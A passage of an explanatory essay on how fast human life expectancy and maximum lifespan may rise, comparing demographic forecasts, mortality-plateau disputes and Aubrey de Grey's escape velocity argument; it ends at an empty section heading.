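# How fast biotechnology will advance within a human lifetime, and why forecasters disagree about life extension

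## What is being forecast, and who disagrees

Life extension means using medicine to lengthen human lives, by treating the diseases of old age or by slowing or reversing ageing itself. In rich countries, the average age is about 40 and life expectancy is just over 80, according to the science writer Andrew Steele's *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (2026). The typical person there has about 40 years left, or slightly more because they have already survived childhood, and a 30-year-old has closer to 50. People now in their thirties will be old in the 2060s and 2070s, and the question is what medicine will be able to do for them by then.

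Informed people make very different forecasts about life extension. In May 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics projected that British life expectancy would rise by about five years between 2024 and 2074. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expects each calendar year of medical progress to add a year or more of healthy life by about 2032. These forecasts conflict, but they also concern different quantities, and much of the argument about life extension comes from people using one phrase for several different events.

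### What the statistics measure

When newspapers report a country's life expectancy, they nearly always mean period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if they faced one calendar year's death rates at every age. A girl born in 2024, however, will face the death rates of 2094 when she turns 70. Cohort life expectancy, the average length of life of the people born in a given year, takes such changes into account. It is partly a forecast while any of those people are still alive.

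The Office for National Statistics illustrates the difference with twins, Chloe and Jack, who were born in 2000. If the death rates of 2026 applied for the rest of their lives, Chloe would have 58.0 years left on average and Jack 54.3, so she would die at 84 and he at 80. The cohort calculation uses the 2026 rate for age 26, the 2027 rate for age 27 and so on. The statisticians project that death rates at each age will fall over time, which gives Chloe 62.6 more years and Jack 59.2. The extra four to five years come entirely from this projection. Earlier generations did gain years this way. Steele's example is a child of the 1950s whose lifespan nobody could have predicted from the death rates of 1955. The new polio vaccine saves the child, who later takes statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) and so lives long enough to receive a cancer treatment of the 2020s.

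The gap is wider for newborns. British girls born in 2024 have a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2; for boys, the figures are 79.4 and 86.9. The size of the gap depends on how fast the forecaster assumes progress will be. The Office for National Statistics assumes that death rates up to age 90 will fall by 1.1% a year in the long run, with smaller improvements above that age and none from 110. With a long-run rate of 0.5% a year, the girls' cohort life expectancy would be 87.1; with 1.9%, it would be 94.0. Comparing one author's cohort figure with another's period figure can therefore make forecasts that agree appear to differ by about seven years.

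Almost all current figures are period figures. The World Health Organization's latest estimate of world life expectancy is 73.3 years for 2023, just below the 73.4 of 2019, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). *All countries*, a table that the French demographic institute INED takes from United Nations data, gives 73.8 for 2026. Among countries, Japan has the highest life expectancy for women, at 87.33 years in 2025, and Sweden the highest for men, at 82.52, according to Japanese health ministry data in Japan Today's *Japanese women lead world in life expectancy for 41st straight year*. Hong Kong, which country rankings tend to leave out, is slightly higher for both sexes, at 88.4 for women and 82.8 for men in 2024, according to official figures in The Star's *Why has Hong Kong women’s life expectancy hit record high?*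 (2025).

Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that any member of a species has reached or could reach, and life expectancy can rise a long way without changing it. Suppose a quarter of a population dies in infancy and everyone else dies at 70. Life expectancy is about 52. If the infant deaths are prevented, it rises to 70, though no adult lives longer. Much of the historical gain in life expectancy came from preventing early deaths. The molecular biologist Venki Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Will we ever achieve immortality?*, notes that human life expectancy has roughly doubled in 150 years, while some people reached great ages centuries ago. Michelangelo, for example, lived to almost 90.

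The longest verified human lifespan is 122 years and 164 days, reached by Jeanne Calment of Arles in France, who lived from 21 February 1875 to 4 August 1997, according to BBC Science Focus' *This is the oldest person in the world alive today*. She is the only person with a verified age above 120, according to LongeviQuest, an organisation that checks the ages of very old people, and her record stood after a challenge in 2023. The ninth person on LongeviQuest's list, Emma Morano of Italy, reached 117. Steele describes a continuing debate among biologists over whether human lifespan has a fundamental limit, with many estimates near 150.

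Averages and records both depend on how the risk of death changes with age. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described the pattern now called the Gompertz law, in which adult death rates rise exponentially with age, doubling about every eight years. If the chance of dying within the year is 1 in 1,000 at age 40, which is roughly right for a rich country, it is 2 in 1,000 at 48, 4 in 1,000 at 56, 32 in 1,000 at 80, and about 1 in 8 at 96.

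The law also shows why large medical successes produce modest gains in length of life. If the death rate halved at every adult age, each person would have the risks of someone eight years younger, and the average life would lengthen by only about eight years. Death rates would take 63 years to halve if they fell at the Office for National Statistics' long-run pace of 1.1% a year.

### Four claims that sound alike

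The most modest forecast is that average life expectancy will keep rising slowly as doctors and public health officials reduce deaths from heart disease, cancer and infection, and more people reach their eighties and nineties. The biology of ageing would stay the same, and the record age would barely change. Steele describes the recent pace as a couple of months of life expectancy gained each year, which would add several years over four decades. The British projections are of this type.

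Other forecasts concern healthspan, the years of life spent in good health. A woman who would have become frail at 70 and died at 85 gains ten years of healthspan if her frailty begins at 80, even if she still dies at 85. The usual measure is healthy life expectancy, which the World Health Organization puts at 62.8 years for the world in 2023, ten and a half years less than life expectancy. Healthy life expectancy has also recovered more slowly from the pandemic and remains 0.4 years below its 2019 level. Preventing early deaths has also changed what people suffer from. Noncommunicable diseases caused 74% of the world's deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, and dementia rose from the 19th leading cause of death to the fifth over the same period. A researcher who says that medicine will transform old age may mean only that people will spend fewer years in poor health, not that anyone will live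 to 130.

No approved medicine is known to slow ageing itself in people. William Mair, who studies the molecular biology of ageing, points out in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that Alzheimer's disease, cancer, cardiovascular disease and diabetes have different causes but share their biggest risk factor, age. A treatment that acted on ageing would therefore postpone all of them together. One way to picture this is as a longer doubling time in the Gompertz law. The risk of death now doubles about every eight years after 40. If it doubled every ten years instead, a person would reach the risk of today's 80-year-old at 90, and the gain would grow with age. The treatment would still only postpone decline, and it would do more for people who started it at 40 than for those who started at 75.

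The boldest proposal is repeated repair, in which doctors would periodically remove or reverse the damage that ageing has already done, so that an old patient's risk of death fell back to a younger person's. Each treatment could be incomplete, as long as it kept the patient alive until a better one arrived. If treatments improved fast enough, patients would reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. The couple of months a year that Steele cites is about a sixth of that rate.

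Writers apply the looser phrase "radical life extension" to both of the last two ideas. Here it means average lives decades longer than today's. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky defines it more narrowly, as a rise in period life expectancy of 0.3 years per calendar year. Forty-five years at that rate would add 13.5 years to life expectancy, which would be extraordinary by recent standards but still far from escape velocity.

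Even the optimists about life extension say they are not forecasting immortality. Kurzweil expects people to keep dying from accidents, violence, disasters and infections. Steele likewise says that a bus or an asteroid could still kill people.

### Who expects what

Olshansky, of the University of Illinois Chicago, is the best-known of the demographers who expect slow gains. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, he and his colleagues examined some of the world's longest-lived populations from 1990 to 2019 and concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless biological ageing can be slowed. This conclusion is about what ordinary medicine can achieve, so a biologist who expects a drug against ageing can accept most of it.

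A second group of demographers reads the historical record more optimistically. James Vaupel, who founded the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Germany and died in 2022, pointed out that life expectancy in the world's best-performing country had risen steadily since about 1840. Demographers who follow him see no good evidence that the rise is close to a ceiling. They forecast that average life expectancy will keep rising, and faster than Olshansky expects. Their case does not depend on any particular drug.

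Biologists disagree too. Ramakrishnan, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ribosome (the cell's protein-making machinery), is the most prominent sceptic. He thinks humans are unlikely to live much beyond 120 without altering the biology of ageing. He considers some of the research promising for better health in old age, but sees no evidence yet of a breakthrough that would abolish ageing. Mair is closer to agnostic. He agrees with Olshansky's group that medicine has not slowed human ageing so far, but adds that nobody in those decades was pursuing a strategy to do so, so we can't tell from the record whether it is possible. Asked whether people will one day live to 300, he says the responsible answer is "I don't know, yet!"

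Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, expects anti-ageing drugs to work in people and extend lives well past the current record. He has a long-running bet with Olshansky about this. Steele also puts his hopes in new treatments. He grants that existing trends would give today's 30- and 40-year-olds a few more years, but stresses that such gains do not happen by themselves.

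Aubrey de Grey, an English gerontologist who trained in computer science, is the main advocate of repair. The Week's *The quest for immortality* (2026) credits him with recasting ageing as an engineering problem, in which accumulated damage can be fixed without first understanding everything that causes it. He calls his programme SENS, for Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence ("senescence" is the biological term for ageing), and he did more than anyone to popularise the idea of escape velocity.

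The remaining optimists expect artificial intelligence to speed up biology as a whole, and most of them work in computing. Gefen reports that Kurzweil expects escape velocity around 2032. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, has said that the end of disease may be a decade or so away. Neither Amodei's nor Hassabis's statement is strictly a forecast of how long people will live, which would also require assumptions about how quickly discoveries become treatments and how much those treatments reduce death rates among the old.

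## Trends in life expectancy and in the oldest ages reached

Demographers forecast lifespans mainly from the history of death rates. The modern argument over that history began with a short article by Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), which tracked the highest female life expectancy of any country in each year since 1840. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little more than 45 years, and Japanese women held it when the article appeared, at almost 85. The record rose in almost a straight line, by 0.243 years per calendar year, or about two and a half years per decade. The men's record rose slightly more slowly, by 0.222 years per year. Each life expectancy here is a period figure, calculated from the death rates of a single year.

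Oeppen and Vaupel tracked the highest national life expectancy at each date because a single country's figure can surge while it catches up with its neighbours and then flatten. The record shows what the best-placed society could do with the knowledge of its time. It also kept rising in a straight line while the causes of progress changed. Most of the gain came from falling death rates among the young before 1950, and among people over 65 after that. A Japanese woman aged 65 had 13 years left on average in 1950 and 22 by the time of the article, and her chance of reaching 100 had risen from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

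Oeppen and Vaupel concluded from this that progress against mortality is steady, and that forecasters should treat a continuation of the line as their central case. If the line continues, record life expectancy would reach 100 around 2060.

### What the proposed ceilings claimed

Oeppen and Vaupel also collected past claims that life expectancy was nearing its maximum. In 1928 Louis Dublin, an American insurance statistician, estimated the lowest death rate each age group could reach and calculated that life expectancy could not pass 64.75 years for either sex. American life expectancy was then about 57. Women outside the Maori population in New Zealand had already reached 65.93 years in 1921, but Dublin had no data for that country. According to Vaupel and Lundstrom, the demographer Paul Demeny assumed in 1984, in long-range forecasts for the World Bank, that no country would exceed 82.5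 years by 2100. Japan's life expectancy for both sexes combined was 83.31 years by about 2012. The ceilings that Oeppen and Vaupel counted as broken were exceeded an average of five years after publication.

Dublin calculated his estimate "in the light of present knowledge" and assumed no radical innovations. It failed partly for lack of data, but also because knowledge advanced, which is a reason to read the conditions on later ceilings as carefully as the numbers.

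The ceiling people still argue about comes from *In search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990). The paper reversed Dublin's question by calculating how far death rates would have to fall for life expectancy at birth to reach a given age. To reach 85, deaths from all causes would have to fall by 55% at every age, or by 60% from age 50 upwards. The Gompertz law gives much the same answer. If the risk of death doubles every eight years, a 55% cut gives everyone the death rates of people about nine years younger, which adds about nine years to the American life expectancy at the time of about 75. Since even curing the major degenerative diseases would cut overall mortality by only about 75%, Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel judged it highly unlikely that life expectancy at birth would exceed 85. They also concluded that life expectancy at 50 should not exceed a further 35 years without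 a breakthrough in controlling the rate of ageing.

Oeppen and Vaupel considered Olshansky's proposed limit on life expectancy to have been broken in 1996, when Japanese women's remaining life expectancy at age 50 passed 35 years. But Olshansky has always defined the limit differently. In 2001, Haycock reported in BioWorld Today that it was 85 years for men and women combined. In *How Realistic is a 100 year life*, a 2024 webinar of the American Federation for Aging Research, Olshansky estimated it at about 85 overall, 88 for women and 82 for men. By that definition, women in one country could not break the limit by passing 85.

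Even on Olshansky's terms, though, life expectancy has now passed his limits. In Hong Kong in 2024 it was 88.4 years for women and 82.8 for men, above both limits, and Swedish men passed 82 in 2025. His forecast has still held up much better than Dublin's, because the limits were exceeded only slightly and after more than 30 years, and the only population above both is one rich city.

Record female life expectancy has also fallen behind Oeppen and Vaupel's trend line. Adding 0.243 years per year to the almost 85 of 2000 gives about 91 for 2025. Japanese women's life expectancy was 87.33 that year, and even Hong Kong women's was more than two years below the line. In *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*, Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020) put Japanese women at just over 87 in 2016 and still described the trend as continuing, but that figure barely changed over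 the next nine years. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but life expectancy had fallen behind the line before it began.

### The slowdown since 1990

Olshansky's group revisited its prediction twice, first in 2001, when it compared ten years of data with the expectation of more optimistic researchers that death rates would fall by 2% a year at every age from 1985. In the United States, the average fall between 1985 and 1995 was about 0.4% a year. The group projected that if that decade's trends continued, life expectancy for both sexes combined would reach 85 in France in 2033, in Japan in 2035 and in the United States in 2182.

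The demographer Ronald Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, told Haycock that he found the American date astonishing, because ten years was far too short a base for long projections. American life expectancy, he said, had risen almost as much between 1995 and 1998 as in the whole decade before. Three more years of data would have brought the date much closer. Lee was right about the method, but American life expectancy then stagnated in the 2010s, as drug deaths rose and progress against heart disease stopped, which nobody could have predicted from either the slow decade or the three fast years.

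Olshansky replied to extrapolators with an analogy from running. The record time for the mile has fallen steadily, and a straight line through the records would eventually reach zero. The limits of the human body rule that out, and he thinks they also rule out an endless rise in life expectancy. The analogy shows that the rise must slow at some point, but it can't be used to predict the level at which that will happen, and Oeppen and Vaupel objected to earlier ceilings because experts kept setting them too low.

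The second test appeared in the 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*. Olshansky and three colleagues took the eight countries with the longest lives (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) and added Hong Kong and the United States. They measured how death rates and life expectancy changed from 1990 to 2019, before the pandemic. Gains slowed almost everywhere. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, the exceptions were South Korea and Hong Kong, whose large gains had come within the previous 25 years. No population was still gaining the 0.3 years per year that the group calls radical life extension.

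They also calculated what share of newborns would live to 100. The average for these populations was 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys. Hong Kong had the highest figures, 12.8% and 4.4%, and the United States was below average, at 3.1% and 1.3%. They concluded that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men, according to a summary in the German medical journal sportärztezeitung. About 70% of women would have to reach 100 for life expectancy to be 110, according to TIME's *Don’t Expect to Live Significantly Longer, at Least Not in This Century*.

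Under the Gompertz law, each extra year of life expectancy requires death rates at all adult ages to fall by at least another 8%. Olshansky's group calculated that mortality would have to fall by 20.3% to raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, and by 9.5% to raise men's from 82 to 83, according to the Lifespan.io article *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* Deaths have also become concentrated in a narrower range of ages, because doctors have prevented many early deaths while the oldest ages reached have hardly changed.

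To show how strange continued radical life extension would look, the group calculated its effects in Japan, where about one in five women would live past 120 and 6% would reach 150. Olshansky told Scientific American that he hoped readers would find this ridiculous. The calculation is a good argument against expecting ordinary medicine to keep extending life at the old pace, but a weaker one against people who expect ageing itself to become treatable. Olshansky's bet with Austad is about whether anyone alive in 2000 will reach 150.

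Most replies accepted the data. Austad called the paper a well-researched account of the recent past. De Grey agreed that average and maximum lifespans will rise by more than another decade only with fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but objected that the title calls such breakthroughs implausible without giving a reason. The title does overreach, but the text is more careful than de Grey suggests, since it makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing and describes its limits as "not brick walls for longevity". Mair, who thinks the historical record cannot show what such treatments could do, told Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health he worried that readers would take the paper as a reason not to fund efforts to develop them.

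Jdanov and Jasilionis (2024), demographers at Vaupel's old institute, objected on different grounds. In *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy*, they agreed that further progress would be difficult but argued that forecasters should also look at leading groups within countries. One such group is the richest 1% of Americans. In 2014 the women in this group lived 89 years on average and the men 87, which is five years past Olshansky's male limit. Rich people differ from others in many ways besides their medical care, so the whole population may not be able to reach that average, but it shows that a sizeable group can live that long without any drug against ageing.

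### Will most of today's children reach 100?

Vaupel and colleagues forecast that if death rates keep falling at their past pace, most children born since 2000 in long-lived countries will reach 100, which appears to directly contradict Olshansky's 15%. They assumed that life expectancy would rise by two years per decade and calculated the age that half of each group of newborns would reach. For those born in 2015, it was 108 in Japan, 105 in France and 100 in the United States.

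The two forecasts differ because of that assumption. In *Research versus Rhetoric*, Vaupel and Rau (2013) were angry that Olshansky and his colleague Bruce Carnes had quoted the hundredth-birthday forecast without its opening "if". They also pointed out that half of a group can reach 100 while its life expectancy stays below 100, because early deaths lower the average age at death more than the median. Olshansky's critics have similarly treated his forecast as unconditional, ignoring its "unless".

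The best evidence that Vaupel's condition will hold is the fall in death rates among old people. In 1950 a Swedish woman aged 85 had a 17% chance of dying within the year; by 2018 it was 7%. In France, a woman of 70 in 2016 had the same risk of dying as a woman of 59 in 1966. In Japan, the corresponding ages were 80 and 67. Vaupel and colleagues found that, on average across four countries and five ages, death had been postponed by about a decade in 50 years. Very old people can also benefit quickly from better conditions. East Germans over 65 had higher death rates than West Germans before reunification in 1990, but the difference soon disappeared afterward.

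This progress weakens at the oldest ages. In Sweden, Vaupel and colleagues found improvement between 80 and 95 but none above that, although French and Japanese women did improve in most years even near 100. Worldwide, a person aged 100 in 1950 had 1.1 years left on average, and by 2023 this had grown by only 0.4 years, according to the blog Economics from the Top Down (2026). For most children to reach 100, death rates among people in their eighties and nineties must keep falling at about the pace of the past half-century, and the decline must spread to ages where it has so far been weak. Vaupel's group listed slower progress, continued progress and a biomedical acceleration as open possibilities, and thought most specialists expected something between the first two.

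### Forecasts for people already alive

Andrew Scott, an economist at London Business School who took part in the 2024 webinar with Olshansky, compares life expectancy to a telescope with five sections, each covering 20 years of life. For a century, life expectancy in rich countries rose as the early sections lengthened. Nearly everyone there now survives to 60, so those sections cannot extend much further, and the last two would have to lengthen very fast for life expectancy to keep rising at its old pace.

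Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, estimated cohort rather than period life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries with low mortality. Many of those people are still alive, so the researchers forecast their future death rates using six methods. Four methods forecast death rates for each calendar year, and the researchers then assembled each cohort's rates by taking its rate at age 60 from one year, at 61 from the next, and so on. The other two forecast each cohort directly. The best-known method, the Lee–Carter model of 1992, finds the pattern in which death rates at different ages have fallen together and extends it into the future.

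For people born between 1900 and 1938, whose lives are almost complete, cohort life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. Oeppen and Vaupel's 0.243 is a period figure, so it is not directly comparable. In rich countries, cohort life expectancy rose from about 62 years for those born in 1900 to about 80 for those born in 1938, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely*. If the gain of 0.46 had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

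All six forecasting methods produced a slowdown in life expectancy gains. In the leading country, the forecast gain was 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, a fall of 37% to 52%. In the median country, it was 0.20 to 0.27 years, down from 0.48. No cohort was forecast to reach an average lifespan of 100.

The methods may be too pessimistic, since some of them have underestimated progress before. To test this, Andrade and colleagues used five of the methods to forecast how long people born between 1919 and 1938 would live, as if this were unknown, and compared the forecasts with the real figures. They then compared these errors with the shortfall from the old trend that the same methods forecast for people born between 1939 and 1958. If a method's past error were as large as its forecast shortfall, the slowdown could be an artefact of the method. The table gives their results for the leading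 country, in years.

| Method | Forecast gain per birth year | Average error, people born 1919–1938 | Forecast shortfall, people born 1939–1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-splines (smoothed death rates) | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2.75 |
| C-STAD (cohorts' ages at death) | 0.28 | 0.92 | 2.98 |
| Lee–Carter | 0.27 | 2.37 | 3.01 |
| Compositional data analysis | 0.24 | 2.06 | 2.85 |
| United Nations, 2024 | 0.23 | no test available | 4.31 |
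| Linear Lee–Carter (cohort version) | 0.22 | 1.53 | 3.62 |

Each method's past error is smaller than its forecast shortfall, but the margins vary a great deal. The error is 13% as large as the shortfall for CP-splines but 79% for Lee–Carter, which on its own would therefore be weak evidence of a slowdown. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (Clark, 2026) compared forecasts made up to 50 years ahead with what happened, and also found Lee–Carter's too low, by 3.2 years on average. Its reconstruction of the United Nations method, however, was 3.3 years too high, and that method is among those that give the sharpest slowdown in the table. It is fairly reassuring that methods with opposite biases agree on a slowdown.

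A stronger reason to believe the result is that much of the slowdown has already happened. Andrade and colleagues used the CP-splines forecasts to divide the gains by age group for Switzerland, often the leading country in life expectancy. Life expectancy grew by an average of 0.52 years per birth year for Swiss cohorts born from 1900 to 1938, but by 0.20 for those born from 1939 to 2000. Smaller gains at ages 0 to 5 account for 0.17 of the 0.32-year difference, and smaller gains at ages 5 to 20 account for another 0.05. Everyone in the study had already passed 20, so the figures for these ages rest on observed deaths. Children in rich countries now rarely die, so further reductions in child mortality can add little to life expectancy.

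To test what would happen if their forecasts were far too cautious, Andrade and colleagues doubled the future rate of mortality decline at every age. This raised the projected gain in Swiss life expectancy from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still below the earlier pace. Nearly all of the increase came from lower mortality after age 60.

These results are strong evidence against simply extending the twentieth-century trend, but much weaker evidence about drugs for old people. In Switzerland, ages 60 and over contributed 0.11 years per birth year to the earlier gain in life expectancy and 0.09 to the forecast gain, a drop that accounts for only 5% of the slowdown. The gains that have run out came from lower childhood mortality, which a drug against ageing would not affect. Once almost everyone survives to 60, nearly all the deaths left to postpone are the ones such a drug would target.

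The same figures also indicate how effective a treatment would have to be just to restore the past pace of gains. Under the doubled forecast, ages under 60 contribute about 0.12 years. Reaching the old Swiss total of 0.52 would require 0.40 from ages over 60, almost four times the 0.11 they contributed for people born between 1900 and 1938. Andrade and colleagues say they are not arguing for or against a biological limit, and that medical breakthroughs could push mortality off the forecast path. They still think it unlikely that even substantial new gains would undo the slowdown for people now alive, which seems right for the kinds of gains seen so far.

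### Regions where lives are still lengthening

National averages can hide regions where life expectancy is still rising. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) collected data on deaths and population from 1992 to 2019 for 450 regions in 13 Western European countries, home to about 400 million people. They smoothed each region's death rates, because rates in small regions are erratic, and compared the top and bottom tenths of regions by life expectancy, reselecting both groups each year.

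Averaged over all regions, men gained about 100 days of life expectancy per year in the 1990s and women about 72. By 2018–2019 the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. The lowest-ranked regions slowed most. Men there gained 129 days a year in the 1990s, when eastern Germany was catching up after reunification, and 59 in the 2010s. In the top tenth of regions, men's gains fell from 90 days a year to 77, and women's from 60 to 44. Bonnet and colleagues call the gains in these top regions remarkably stable and take them as support for the view that life expectancy has not reached its limit.

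"Stable" understates the slowdown among women, whose gains fell by about a quarter. Oeppen and Vaupel's historical pace equals 89 days of life expectancy a year for women and 81 for men. In the 2010s, life expectancy in the best region of each year rose by 96 days a year for men, faster than the historical pace, and by 48 for women, roughly half of it. Part of men's progress may be a one-off because they have been catching up with women. Women are closer to any limit, and their life expectancy in the best places in Europe is still rising, but more slowly than the historical pace.

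The leading regions also change over time. When Bonnet and colleagues followed the regions that led in the 1990s, they found a slowdown, and the steady gains appear only when new leaders replace those regions. Between 2005 and 2019, the western part of inner London rose from 132nd place to first in life expectancy for men, and from 247th to 15th for women. Better health care may explain some of that rise, and so may a change in who lives there, since economic growth in these years was concentrating in big cities. If healthier people move into a region, its average rises without anyone living longer.

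Between ages 55 and 74, the annual fall in the chance of dying slowed from 2.1% in the 1990s to 0.7% in the 2010s for women, and from 2.0% to 1.2% for men. There was no such slowdown between 75 and 84, where death rates fell by about 1.4% a year in the 2010s for both sexes. If people were reaching a biological limit, progress should slow first among the oldest. Instead it slowed in late middle age, when smoking, alcohol, poor diet and inactivity have large effects. Bonnet and colleagues link the rising mortality of western German women to a smoking epidemic that came later there than elsewhere, and that of eastern German men partly to the hardships of the early 1990s. These explanations are tentative because they did not analyse causes of death, and their oldest age group stops at 84.

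This suggests that at least some of the recent European slowdown can be reversed by ordinary means. Bonnet and colleagues recall that many people in the 1960s also thought progress had run out, because infectious diseases had nearly disappeared, but that better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought decades of further gains. They think treatments for cancer or dementia could have a similar effect. That would add some years to average life expectancy, and demographers on both sides are arguing about gains of that size.

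### The oldest ages reached

Researchers also disagree about maximum lifespan. In 2016 Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued in *Nature* that human lifespan has a natural limit of about 115 years. They found that the age of the oldest person to die each year in France, Japan, Britain and the United States rose until the mid-1990s and then levelled off. They treated Jeanne Calment, who died at 122, as a rare exception, and estimated the chance of anyone living past 125 in a given year at less than 1 in 10,000.

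Critics objected that the paper had fitted one line to the years before 1995 and another to the years after, with the break chosen by looking at the data. Each point on the chart is one person's death, and Calment's in 1997, near the start of the second line, tilts that line downwards. Another team reanalysed the same data without the break and found that the limit was rising quickly. Vijg has complained that he and his colleagues were accused of using flawed data, though nobody found a flaw. That is a fair defence of the data, but the more serious objection was to how they analysed it.

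Calment's record does not settle whether the oldest age reached will keep rising. Vaupel and colleagues report that the age of the world's oldest person has risen by about 0.12 years per year, roughly half the pace of record life expectancy. Since 1899, a new record has been set about every 12 years on average, but one earlier record lasted 52 years. Calment's has now stood for 29. Statisticians have disagreed about how surprising this is. One group estimated a 20% chance that somebody would have beaten her record between 1997 and 2017, and another estimated 75%.

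If the risk of death kept doubling every eight years at extreme ages, as it would under the Gompertz law, death within a year would soon become almost certain, which would limit lifespan in practice. Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that the risk stops rising. In carefully checked records of nearly 4,000 Italians who had reached 105, the annual risk levelled off from that age at around 50%. Vaupel and colleagues cite a similar plateau after 110 in data from several countries.

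Saul Newman, then at the Australian National University, replied that errors in recorded ages could create such a plateau in death rates. Real 108-year-olds are so rare that a few 95-year-olds with wrong birth dates make up a noticeable share of those recorded as 108. Their lower death rate makes the group's death rate look flatter with age than it is, and the distortion grows at older ages as the genuine members die off. Kenneth Wachter, one of Barbi's co-authors, answered that the Italian records were too well validated to contain errors on the scale Newman needed. The dispute continues because so few people reach these ages.

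If the annual risk of death plateaus at 50% after age 110, no particular age is impossible, but very great ages are still unlikely. About 1 in 1,000 people who reach 110 would live to 120, about 1 in a million to 130, and about 1 in a trillion to 150. A researcher can therefore believe that human lifespan has no limit and still expect nobody to reach 150 without new medicine.

In 2021, Michael Pearce and Adrian Raftery of the University of Washington forecast the oldest age anyone will reach by 2100, combining a constant risk of death above 110 with projections of how many people will reach that age. They estimated that someone will almost certainly pass Jeanne Calment's record of 122 by then. They put the chance that somebody reaches 124 at 99%, 127 at 68% and 130 at 13%. The record rises in their model mainly because many more people are projected to reach 110.

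In 2021 Timothy Pyrkov and colleagues used repeated blood tests to measure how quickly the body returns to normal after a disturbance such as an illness. Recovery slowed with age, and when they extended the trend, it reached the point of no recovery between the ages of 120 and 150. They took this as the limit of human lifespan. According to *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a review of longevity research, the limit would apply even under ideal biological conditions. But it is extrapolated far beyond the ages of the people tested, and a modest change in the trend's slope at 90 would move it by decades.

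All of these limits, whether 115 or 150, describe people whose ageing had not been treated. The biologist Matt Kaeberlein says that "unmodified" human lifespan seems to top out at about 120 to 130 years for individuals, and probably near 100 for the average of a population. If he is right, better hospitals and healthier habits will not produce a 150-year-old without a change in the biology of ageing. Death records cannot show whether such a change is possible or when it might come, just as the records of untreated mice could not have shown how long treated mice would live. Austad said in the 2024 webinar that researchers once thought a mouse of two and a half years was very old, and that with drugs, diets and genetic changes they can now produce mice that live for four and a half.

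## The escape velocity argument and its arithmetic

Aubrey de Grey's *Escape Velocity* (2004) makes the best-known argument that people now alive could outlive Jeanne Calment by centuries. The argument does not start from death records. The short article reviews a book of economists' essays on longer lives and faults them for expecting too little.

De Grey describes ageing as damage the body does to itself by staying alive. Metabolism produces harmful by-products, and some build up until organs fail. He argues that doctors could remove this buildup without knowing every step by which it causes disease. Partial repairs would keep patients alive while researchers improved the treatment fast enough to stay ahead of the remaining damage.

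De Grey sorts the damage into seven kinds and proposes a repair for each.

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Loss of cells that the body does not replace | Stem cells |
| Mutations in the cell nucleus that lead to cancer | Deleting the genes with which cells lengthen their telomeres (the caps on chromosomes), so that no tumour can keep growing |
| Mutations in mitochondria, the cell's power plants | Backup copies of the mitochondrial genes in the nucleus |
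| Senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but do not die | Killing them selectively |
| Chemical cross-links that stiffen the material between cells | Drugs that break the links |
| Waste between cells, such as the amyloid of Alzheimer's disease | Vaccines that prompt the immune system to clear it |
| Waste inside cells | Microbial enzymes that can digest it |

All seven were discovered by the early 1980s, and de Grey takes the lack of additions since then as a sign that the list is complete. In *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006), he estimated that a full set of repairs would probably cut the risk of dying from today's age-related causes to about the present risk of dying from a bacterial infection.

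Other gerontologists in 2004 were looking for drugs that imitate calorie restriction, the lifelong reduction in food intake that lengthens the lives of rodents. Many of them predicted that such drugs would extend human life by about 20% and thought a larger gain inconceivable. De Grey expected even less. He reasoned that famines last about as long for mice as for humans, so evolution should have given both species the ability to wait out a similar number of years. A diet that gives a mouse one more year would then give a person not much more than one. He thought repair could do better because doctors can always make it more thorough, whereas a drug that slows metabolic damage soon reaches its limit.

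De Grey's case for a first, partial success depends on how long people already live. A 30% increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients about 20 more years, which he calls "an eternity in science", and a second generation of treatments could add another 30%. The same percentage would give a mouse less than a year. In Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, he compares the later improvements to those in aviation. People misjudged for centuries how hard it was to fly, but once they had one working aircraft, they could predict fairly well how to build better ones.

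De Grey also tested the idea with Chris Phoenix in a computer model, described in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns* (2007). They simulated the build-up of damage, checked that the simulated people died at realistic ages, and then added repairs. They found that a "plausible rate of progress" could extend life indefinitely once the treatments passed a threshold of effectiveness. The model shows that the argument is coherent, but experiments would have to show whether real treatments can reach the threshold and then improve at the assumed rate.

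### How fast death rates would have to fall

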